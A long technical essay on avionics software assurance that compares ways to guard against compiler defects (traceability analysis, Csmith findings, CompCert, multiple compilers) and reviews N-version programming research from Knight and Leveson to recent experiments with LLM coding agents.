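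The C language can also cause surprises because it leaves some operations undefined. One is adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so a compiler may assume that a program never does this. Several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though they also calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. In Google's Native Client, which runs untrusted programs in isolation, a routine tidying of the source introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler replaced a safety check with an instruction that does nothing. The compiler had followed the rules of C, but a reviewer could easily have missed the error in the source.

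Even a correct compiler produces instructions that don't match the source line by line. It may add a check that an array index is within range. On a 32-bit processor, it may replace a 64-bit division with a call to a library routine that has its own branches. In a GCC mailing-list thread, *source code to object code tracetability*, an engineer learned that the compiler also removes some source constructs under the -O2 optimisation setting, because the program never uses their results.

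### The level A rule

DO-178C lets engineers measure structural coverage on either source code or object code. At level A, they must also look for code added by the compiler or linker that they cannot trace directly to the source, and show that it is correct. Covering this code with tests is not enough because, as Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* points out, a test can exercise code and still fail.

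The previous edition, DO-178B, contained the same rule but left it out of its tables of objectives, so some people called it a "hidden objective", according to Military Aerospace's *Rockwell Collins achieves DO-178 certification using traceability analysis* (2013). DO-178C includes it in the tables. Levels B and C have no equivalent rule, so the main protection against compiler defects at those levels is running the tests on the compiled program.

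Manufacturers have not usually qualified the compiler. Under DO-178C, once they have successfully verified the software, "the compiler is considered acceptable for that product". This makes sense for a conventional compiler, because its good record on other programs is little evidence of how it will compile a new one.

### Comparing samples by hand

A 2002 position paper by certification authorities, CAST-12, described how to do the comparison by hand. It is now defunct, but companies have continued to use its approach. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) is a 545-page example for the Ada programming language and a PowerPC processor. AdaCore, which makes the compiler, went through these steps:

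1. Fix the compiler version, its options and the list of language features that programmers may use.
2. Write a short sample program for each permitted feature, and for some combinations, such as a loop inside an "if" statement.
3. Compile the samples and compare the instructions with the source, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls.
4. Write requirements for any added code, test it against them, and check which instructions the tests ran.

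One sample shifts the bits of an eight-bit number to the left by a variable number of places. The source is a single statement with no condition, but the compiler adds a comparison and a jump because it handles shifts of eight places or more separately. A test that shifts by three places covers the whole source statement but only one side of the jump, so it would miss a mistake on the other side. Shifts are one of 48 kinds of code that AdaCore had to test separately.

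The results of the comparison hold only for the compiler, options and coding rules that the engineers examined, so projects freeze all three. If any of them changes, engineers have to repeat at least part of the comparison. A frozen compiler also keeps its defects, so engineers need to follow its maker's defect reports and check whether each newly reported defect affects their program.

Rockwell Collins used this procedure for the level A software in a cockpit display system, and the authorities accepted it. The company reduced the work by leaving out features it didn't need, such as exception handlers.

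The main weakness is that engineers examine samples instead of the program that will fly. An optimising compiler may treat a statement differently depending on what surrounds it, and nobody can write a sample for every combination. The engineer on the GCC mailing list worried that two statements that behaved predictably when compiled separately might not do so when compiled together.

### Tracing the whole program automatically

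Brauer and colleagues built RTT-STO for the same Airbus project as their coupling analysis tool. RTT-STO compares all the source code with all the object code.

Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016) describes four analyses. The first compares the branches in the source code with those in the object code. The second looks for hidden library calls, and the third checks that the compiler set aside the right amount of memory for each variable. The fourth traces every instruction that writes to memory back to the source statement that produced it.

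The fourth analysis is particularly useful because tests are poor at finding unwanted writes. Someone testing the spoiler rule checks whether the spoilers deploy, but not whether the program also overwrote a value the brakes use. That value might not matter until much later in the flight.

The tool marks an item as failed whenever it cannot prove the item correct, and an engineer then examines it. According to its maker, the tool typically proves more than 90 per cent of memory accesses correct. In a program with 20,000 accesses, engineers might therefore have to check up to 2,000.

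These analyses mostly examine structure, so they could miss wrong arithmetic. In the Ubuntu example, the object code could branch correctly and write its answer to the right place, but the answer would still be wrong. Finding that mistake would require a test with numbers that expose it or a check of what the instructions calculate.

### Why covering every machine branch is not MC/DC

Some manufacturers have proposed measuring coverage on the object code instead of measuring MC/DC, the level A coverage measure, on the source code. The spoiler rule shows why the two measurements are not equivalent. The rule is (A or B) and C, where A is weight on wheels, B is high wheel speed and C is idle thrust.

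A compiler commonly turns this into three branches. The program checks A first. If A is true, it skips B and checks C. If A is false, it checks B, and goes on to C only if B is true. Three tests take every branch both ways:

| Test | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Skipped | True | Deploy |
| 2 | False | False | Skipped | Stay down |
| 3 | False | True | False | Stay down |

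The spoilers stay down in both tests with A false, whether B is true or false. So no test shows that high wheel speed can change the result, and a program that ignored wheel speed would give the same three results. MC/DC requires a fourth test, with A false and both B and C true. In that test, the correct program deploys the spoilers, while the one that ignores wheel speed leaves them down.

The *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), written at Boeing for the FAA, uses the same expression. It explains that a coverage tool has to record which path the program took through the whole decision, because recording each branch separately is not enough. EASA's draft memorandum *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011) proposed that object-code coverage should require at least as many tests as MC/DC. The three tests above would not meet that condition.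 The manufacturer would also have to show that the compiler skips conditions in the way the analysis assumes.

Measuring coverage only on the source also leaves gaps. In object-oriented programs, the compiler may build a table that the running program uses to choose which routine to call. This table exists only in the object code, so source coverage cannot show whether the tests have exercised all of it. For programs that use such features, Chilenski and Kurtz recommend tracing source to object code at levels B and C as well, or measuring coverage on both source and object code.

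### How common compiler defects are

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, they investigated the compiler used for that version.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 defects to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Some of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical equipment.

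Wrong code is more dangerous than a crash during compilation, because a crash produces no program that could be installed in an aircraft. The newest compiler versions generated wrong code much less often than older ones. In an experiment with a million random programs, the wrong-code rate was 0.0054 per cent for GCC 4.5.0 and 0.0002 per cent for LLVM 2.8. The rates were low partly because the compiler teams had already fixed bugs reported from earlier Csmith tests.

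Turning off optimisation avoids some compiler defects, but not all. With optimisation off, Csmith still exposed two wrong-code defects in GCC and nine in LLVM.

Researchers continue to find compiler defects. *GapForge* (2026) reports 12 failures in GCC 14.3 and LLVM 19.1. In four, the compiler produced wrong code, and the rest were crashes. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 defects in the two compilers from a 72-hour test, but only 48 came from programs that could compile, and many of the others matter little for flight software.

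*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) collected 124 wrong-code defects in LLVM and tried to trigger them from Rust programs. Of these, 32 could be reproduced only by giving LLVM its own internal code directly. A compiler defect therefore does not necessarily affect every language or program that uses the compiler.

These figures don't give the probability that a compiler will introduce a defect into a particular flight-control program. Random programs contain odd combinations that aviation coding rules forbid, so results from them probably overstate the risk. But flight software also uses features that Csmith did not generate, notably numbers with fractional parts, so the experiments did not measure some relevant risks.

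### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a mathematical proof. The proof guarantees that if CompCert compiles a program successfully, and the program runs without any undefined operation, the assembly code (a readable form of the machine instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the source (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

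CompCert translates a program in a series of steps, each with its own intermediate language. Its developers defined mathematically what a program means in each language, then proved that each step preserves that meaning and therefore that the whole series does. The proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq, verifies the proof.

CompCert's guarantee doesn't cover how long the program takes to run. It also doesn't cover undefined operations, so engineers need another method, such as a sound static analyser, to show that the source has none. People still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of C and the processor, some unproved parts of the compiler, and the assembler and linker that turn its output into the final program. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, supplies a separate tool that compares the linked program with the assembly code.

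Csmith exposed six defects that produced wrong code, all in the unproved part of the compiler that first reads the source. In one, the compiled program evaluated "−1 is less than or equal to 1" as false. Two more defects arose because the description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, though the assembler caught the resulting errors.

Yang and colleagues found none of the optimisation defects in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler's first stage. By early 2011, Yang's team had tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding any case where it produced wrong code.

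John Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, later ran two more tests of a million programs each on newer versions, and again found no wrong code from CompCert. GCC, with its optimiser off, produced wrong code once. Mainstream compilers can do almost as well as CompCert on this test if they don't optimise, but CompCert can optimise without adding the usual risk of wrong code.

The record since then is good but not perfect. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert wrote out in the wrong order, and two others whose effects on the processor CompCert's developers had described incorrectly. The proof could not reveal these defects because it relied on the faulty parts being correct.

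### CompCert in aircraft

Airbus had avoided compiler optimisation for flight-control software so that each source construct would produce a predictable pattern of instructions. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues tested the CompCert compiler on level A flight-control software to see whether its correctness proof could replace those patterns and allow faster code.

The Technical University of Munich also switched to CompCert for speed. Its flight-control computer had about 125,000 lines of code, and as the engineers added functions, code compiled by GCC without optimisation struggled to finish each calculation in time. In a nuclear-industry project, the engine maker MTU calculated that CompCert reduced processor load by about 28 per cent compared with its conventional compiler, according to the reseller INDES.

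In early 2026, CompCert became the first compiler to earn certification credit for critical avionics software, on a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. AbsInt gives its account in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*. The manufacturer can use the compiler's proof as evidence that the object code preserves properties of the source, even with optimisation. A proof about the source can then replace some tests of the object code. The CompCert project calls the qualification a "huge effort". Another aircraft project would still have to justify using the compiler for its own software.

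### Running several compilers side by side

Another defence, proposed by Regehr, is to compile the same source with several compilers, perhaps for different processors, and compare the programs' outputs in flight. If one compiler had introduced a mistake, the other programs could outvote the faulty one. The Boeing 777 uses different compilers in its flight-control computers.

The proposal depends on different compilers making different mistakes. The Csmith evidence is encouraging because the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. Regehr suggests this is because most of the defects were deep inside the optimisers, where each compiler represents the program differently.

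The comparison would not have revealed a wrong answer that every compiler gave. Csmith also did not test the trickier parts of C, where several compiler teams might misread the same rule. In earlier work, all the compilers sometimes mishandled "volatile" variables, whose values can change outside the program's control. Flight software may use such variables to read sensors, but the researchers had not checked whether different compilers made the same mistakes with them.

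Two compilers can also share code. GCC uses much of the same optimiser for different processors, so choosing different processors does not guarantee different compiler defects. Using more compilers also cannot correct a mistake in the source code, such as the one in the runway routine.

### Choosing between the four methods

| Method | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples by hand | Skilled staff, and repeated work when the compiler or options change | Defects that appear only in the full program; reading mistakes |
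| Automated tracing | Buying and qualifying the tool; examining what it cannot prove | Wrong calculations in code with the right structure |
| Verified compiler | Qualifying it for the project; possibly changing language or processor | Defects in unproved parts; undefined operations in the source |
| Several compilers side by side | Extra computers, and object-code checks for each compiler | Source defects; mistakes that the compilers share |

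For a new level A program in C, automated tracing seems a better starting point than comparing samples by hand alone, because it examines the code that will run on the aircraft. CompCert offers stronger protection against wrong calculations and is most attractive when the program also needs to run faster. Manual comparison of samples remains reasonable for a small program with strict coding rules, especially if the company can reuse an earlier study.

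Using several compilers makes most sense on an aircraft that already has different processors, because the manufacturer has to compile the source separately for each one anyway. Other projects can get part of the benefit on the ground by compiling the program with two different compilers, running the same tests on both copies and investigating any difference in the results. This needs no extra equipment on the aircraft, but it can only reveal defects that the tests trigger.

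## Writing several versions of the same program

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter chooses between the outputs. This is meant to guard against programmers' mistakes, which would remain in every copy if the same source code were compiled with several compilers.

In 1977, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and L. Chen proposed writing several versions of the same program. Avizienis later suggested that combining versions that had not been fully verified might produce highly reliable software at a lower cost. Whether this works depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same input, which researchers have measured and debated since the 1980s.

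### From one specification to several programs

A typical project goes through five steps:

1. A coordinator issues one specification, which also says which results the versions must produce for comparison and how closely they must agree.
2. Separate teams write the versions and may not discuss the work with each other.
3. Teams send questions to the coordinator in writing. If a question exposes a flaw in the specification, every team gets the correction.
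4. Each version has to pass an acceptance test.
5. The accepted versions run in parallel, and the voter passes on a result that a majority supports.

The third step can take a lot of work if the specification is poor. Bishop reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that each team in a NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions, compared with 11 in a later experiment that reused a revised version of the specification.

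Small rounding differences between correct programs matter more when the output is a yes-or-no decision. If the true wheel speed is very close to 72 knots, one version of the spoiler controller might calculate 71.99 and keep the panels down, while another calculates 72.01 and raises them. To prevent this, the designers can make the versions agree on a wheel speed before any of them determines whether the aircraft has landed. However, each intermediate value they must agree on requires the teams to divide up the problem in the same way, which leaves less room for their programs to differ.

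At a minimum, different people write each version. A project can also require different programming languages, tools or algorithms. For example, one team might test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and another by calculating the area of the triangle they form. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, which tested some of these requirements on a large collection of programs, calls their effectiveness an open question. Bishop found that the choice of language affected how many mistakes programmers made, but had little effect on how many of those mistakes the versions shared.

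Writing the versions from different specifications could help most, because specification mistakes tend to survive testing. In an early German experiment with reactor-protection software, 12 of the 104 known mistakes came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another reactor project, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every mistake that remained when the researchers compared the finished programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of those mistakes affected one version and two affected a pair. But two specifications may differ slightly in what they require, and then the versions will disagree even if every programmer follows their specification correctly. Bishop concluded that projects would in practice use one good specification unless they could prove that several were equivalent.

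### The ideal gain

A three-version system loses its correct majority when at least two versions fail on the same input. Write P₁₂ for the probability that versions 1 and 2 both fail, and P₁₂₃ for the probability that all three do. Then

P(system fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

The last term is there because an input that defeats all three versions is counted once in each pair, so two of those three counts have to come off. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are statistically independent, each pair term is p² and P₁₂₃ is p³. This gives the formula used earlier for three computers, in a shorter form:

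P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³

| One version fails on | Three versions fail on | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 2 | 1 in 2 | None |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 36 | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,356 | 34 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in about 334,000 | 334 times |

When the probability p that a version fails is small, voting among three versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 1/(3p), so good versions gain far more from voting than bad ones. Voting helped little in one of the early UCLA experiments, whose programs failed on 27 per cent of the test cases. The formula predicts that groups of three would fail on 18 per cent. The measured figure was 20 per cent, which was close to the prediction but still far too high for an aircraft.

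When each version is already reliable, even a small overlap in failures removes most of the benefit of using three versions. Suppose each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, and any two versions share a tenth of their failures. Each pair then fails together on 1 input in 10,000. If all three never fail together, a system that takes a majority vote fails on 3 inputs in 10,000, which is 3.3 times better than one version. It would be 334 times better if the versions failed independently.

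### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether failures in separately written versions of the same program are statistically independent. They reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

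All the students programmed in Pascal but could choose their own methods. They could consult books, but not each other, and they sent their questions by email. Each got 15 worked examples for debugging, along with a function for comparing numbers that was meant to keep harmless rounding differences from being mistaken for failures.

Every program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Two hundred tests catch programs that fail often but can miss rare mistakes. The least reliable program in the final collection failed on almost 1 per cent of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 random tests.

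The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and a million such events would take about 20 years if one happened every ten minutes.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The programs averaged about 700 failures per million inputs, and the worst had 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

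Some coincidences would happen by chance. To estimate how many, Knight and Leveson took each program's measured failure rate and calculated the probability that no program fails on a given input, then the probability that exactly one does. What remains is the probability P that two or more fail together. Over a million tests this gives about 127 expected cases, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, so the observed number was ten times too high. The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations:

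z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))

Here K is 1,255 and n is a million, which gives a z of 100.51. Any z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject statistical independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Writing versions at different universities did not prevent them from failing on the same tests. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice in a million tests, but they did so 325 times.

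### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 mistakes in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or if it is zero, which happens when the other two points lie in the same direction. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of the code differed. Every input that made the second program fail also made the first one fail.

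Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so they can give different answers in borderline cases. This shared mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so the number of shared mistakes is a poor measure of the number of shared failures.

Other mistakes were ordinary slips that another programmer was unlikely to repeat, so voting is well suited to catching them. For example, one programmer typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests.

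Different mistakes also caused versions to fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) attributed this to special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. If some inputs are hard for all the programmers, failures will cluster on them even when the programmers never communicate.

Bishop describes another mechanism that makes versions fail together, and it does not need hard inputs. Suppose a program gives the answer "true" if any of 20 conditions is true. A mistake that wrongly makes one condition true has no effect if another condition is true, so it causes a failure only when the right answer is "false". Suppose the right answer is "false" on 1 input in 100, and two versions contain unrelated mistakes, in different conditions, that each cause a failure on a random tenth of those inputs. Each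 version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if the failures were statistically independent, both versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both mistakes can cause failures only on the same 1 per cent of inputs, and both versions fail on 1 in 100 of those. They therefore fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

The anti-missile program contains many conditions joined by "or", so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. The spoiler rule has the same structure on a small scale, because a wrong weight signal matters only if thrust is idle and the wheels are turning slowly.

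### The dispute

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

The critics called the Virginia and Irvine development process casual and argued that a careful one would have removed most of the shared mistakes before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method in Avizienis's own earlier papers, and that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They agreed that their procedures were not good enough for life-critical software, but asked for experiments showing that a stricter process reduces coincident failures.

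The critics also said that a newer UCLA experiment, with six programs in six languages, had found very few identical mistakes. This did not refute the 1986 result, because the UCLA researchers had not published how often their programs failed together. Knight and Leveson added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the programs could differ. Their own specification was six pages long and left the methods to the programmers. The critics saw the short specification as a sign that the problem was too small. Both problems were small by industrial standards, with Pascal programs of roughly 550 and 1,290 lines.

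Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, no answer wins a majority, so he did not count this as a failure of the system. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without an answer has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the aircraft can safely do without the function. The distinction disappears when the output is yes or no, because two wrong answers are then always the same and win the vote.

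Nearly all these experiments, including those at UCLA, used students, which is a weakness. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody had shown that they would have a smaller proportion of their mistakes in common. One participant with more than ten years of scientific programming experience made mistakes that caused failures coinciding with those of a student who had no professional experience.

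Knight and Leveson claimed only that the failures of their programs were not statistically independent, and the data clearly support that claim. Voting still reduced failures, from 700 per million inputs for a single version to about 40 for groups of three. Three equally reliable, statistically independent versions would have failed about 1.5 times per million inputs.

### Later experiments with people

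NASA organised a larger experiment with a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on four faces. The program must detect and ignore failed sensors. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) used 20 versions that 60 programmers from four universities had developed and certified.

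In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) traced the coincident failures to particular mistakes. The program compares each face with the other three, which makes six comparisons. If face A has a bad sensor, the comparisons AB, AC and AD should fail. But sometimes two good faces also disagreed slightly, so a fourth comparison failed. Five of the 20 versions mishandled this, mostly because their programmers had assumed it could not happen. The faulty code was different in each of the five. One version declared the whole system failed, another did not try to find the bad sensor, and a third searched in an order that sometimes missed it.

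Published estimates of the gain from voting in this experiment differ widely. Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop puts the average improvement at only four times, and a later comparison puts it at 80 to 330 times. These summaries used different methods, and a few bad programs had a large effect on the results. A project that builds three versions gets only one of the possible groups, so its improvement could be far from the average. According to Bishop, 60 to 80 per cent of the groups masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. Of the groups that did not, a tenth reduced failures by 20 per cent or less.

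*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also describes a 20-version experiment, found that up to 14 programs contained the same mistake. Most of the shared mistakes were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both. This partly supports the UCLA critics, since better testing and a clearer specification would have removed much of the overlap.

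*Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 students in 15 teams wrote versions of an automatic landing program. They worked from a revised specification under strict rules on communication. Twelve versions reached the final analysis. After a first acceptance test, seven of the 12 had no known mistakes, and groups of three were about 13 times as reliable as single versions. After a second test, 11 of the 12 had no known mistakes, so every possible group of three had a correct majority, although a single version picked at random would very probably have been correct too.

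In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote NASA's sensor program again, this time from a mature specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran 100,000 tests on each version. Thirty versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two of them failed together on 57 tests, and no test caused three or more to fail.

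If the failures had been statistically independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 62 tests, slightly more than the observed total. The two totals are close partly by luck, since one pair of versions failed together three times as often as expected, while another pair never did, although chance alone would have produced about 17 cases. The versions in the second pair failed in different kinds of situation, as a designer of dissimilar versions would hope.

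Cai and colleagues calculated that three versions were about 15,000 times as reliable as one. That figure is too high because they counted each failing pair in only one group of three, when with 34 versions each pair belongs to 32 such groups. After correcting for this, three versions average 0.3 failures per 100,000 tests, compared with 139 for one version, which makes them about 460 times as reliable. This is still by far the best result for voting in any of these experiments, but it is based on only four faulty programs.

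Small samples are a problem throughout this research, because one careless programmer can change the result. Programming contests provide much larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to a single specification, which make more than 650 million possible pairs. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on a contest website with over 2.5 million programs for more than 1,500 problems. Such collections are large enough to show how results vary from one problem to another. However, the programs are short answers to puzzles, and the website tells entrants whether an answer is wrong, so they resemble avionics software less than the student projects do.

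### Whether voting pays anyway

According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), Les Hatton argued that multi-version systems can deliver useful gains even though their failures are not statistically independent. The 1986 data support this up to a point. Three versions failed about 17 times less often than one, which is a useful improvement even though theory had predicted a factor of several hundred.

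A harder test of writing several versions is whether it works better than spending the same money on one version. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had made this comparison. They cited one exception, by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the mistakes that caused coincident failures. This result counts against relying on tests alone, but it also means that voting is least effective against the mistakes most likely to survive testing.

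The benefit of using several versions also depends on the quality of each one. Bishop assigns each version a probability of containing no defects. If that probability is 90 per cent, a single version has a 10 per cent chance of being defective, while the chance that at least two of three versions are defective is 2.8 per cent. At 99 per cent, the figures are 1 per cent and 0.03 per cent. At 50 per cent, using three versions has no benefit unless the defective versions fail on different inputs. Manufacturers therefore cannot, as Avizienis had once hoped, save money by verifying each version less and relying on the vote to compensate.

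A manufacturer also cannot use the formula to claim a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low rates. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independence would mean that both failed together once in ten billion hours. Nobody can run them long enough to find out whether they actually fail together a thousand times as often.

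### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Until recently, each extra version of a program needed another team. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, now make extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues used these agents to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification, a 200-case screening test and a million random tests.

The experiment combined five agent systems with 23 models and three languages to make 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller ones. Companies have since released stronger models, so the failure rates are out of date.

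Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the screen. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. Among the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed in the million tests, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were statistically independent. The test statistic was 29.2, which is lower than in 1986 but still very strong evidence against independence.

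Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in line, so the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

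This mistake appeared in programs written in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in programs from several agent systems, so changing the language did not prevent it. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs voting together. The ideal formula, which assumes that programs fail independently, predicts 3 × 0.000387², or about 0.45 failures per million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about three, instead of the factor of more than 800 that the formula predicts.

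A mistake shared by 18 of the 48 programs could explain most of the published failures, if it made them all fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three with at least two of those programs would then fail on all 419. There are 5,406 such groups, or 31 per cent of the total, so they would add about 131 failures to the average per group, which is nearly the whole published average. They would also make up almost all of the 5,452 groups that failed at all. A project choosing three programs at random would thus have had about a two-in-three chance of perfect results and a one-in-three chance of almost no protection from the shared mistake.

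| Experiment | Versions | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, three versions | Ideal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA, four universities (rates from Knight and Leveson's reply) | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |
| Hong Kong (corrected) | 34 | 1,390 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Coding agents | 48 | 387 | 131 | 0.45 |

The last column assumes that all versions in an experiment are equally reliable. In the Hong Kong experiment, nearly all the failures came from three programs, which is why the measured result could be better than the "ideal" one.

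Ron and colleagues consider their result strong evidence that voting among agent-written programs is useful. It is useful for removing the occasional terrible program, since no group of three failed more than 419 times. But all 11 accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, passed every test, so choosing the right agent would have achieved more than voting. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have seen solutions to it during training.

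### Twelve models and 224 problems

Results from a single specification with one tempting mistake may be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They asked 12 models to solve 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

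They measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

effectiveness = actual gain in reliability ÷ gain expected under statistical independence

A score of 1 would mean voting did as well as the theory predicts. Groups of three programs scored 0.43, and groups of five scored 0.44. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for groups of three and 91 per cent for groups of five.

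Groups of three programs from one model scored only 0.27, and groups of five scored 0.24. Mixing models raised the score to 0.44. Mixing languages helped less, raising it from 0.37 to 0.44, and changing the prompt had little effect, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Overlap was also greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. This is a problem for aviation because testers are most likely to miss defects on such inputs.

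The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They relied on the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. This mistake caused different programs to fail different tests.

No combination of models did better than the best single model. The strongest pair solved 97 per cent of problems, while GPT-OSS, one of its members, solved 98 per cent alone. Adding a weaker program to a strong one can make the result worse, because the weaker program's errors can change the outcome of the vote.

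The 12 models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were small or old by late 2026. Much stronger models exist, and they may share fewer failures, because the stronger models in this study had failures less like those of the others. However, the comparison of 71 models by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, found that accurate models shared many errors on general questions. Programs from the same strong model also still failed together, so upgrading every version to one company's latest model would be a poor way to get variety.

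### Comparing versions on the ground

Extra versions can help engineers find mistakes even if they never fly. Engineers can compare their results on the ground, as they can with programs from different compilers, without working out each correct answer beforehand. In a repeat of the three-country reactor project, this method found 31 of 33 mistakes. On a sample of Knight and Leveson's programs, it found 18 of 27, as many as more laborious methods did.

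Bishop thinks the difference may be partly due to what the researchers counted as a detection. In the reactor project, researchers examined all the programs whenever any two disagreed. With the Knight–Leveson programs, a mistake counted as found only if a correct majority outvoted it. If two of the three programs shared a mistake, they outvoted the correct one and the mistake went undetected.

Comparing versions during testing on the ground can expose a mistake if even one version gives a different output, whereas voting in flight requires most versions to be right. In the coding-agent experiment, the circle mistake caused nearly a third of the groups of three to fail. Because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, comparing all 48 would have exposed the mistake on any of the 419 inputs that triggered it. About one random test in 2,400 would use one of those inputs.

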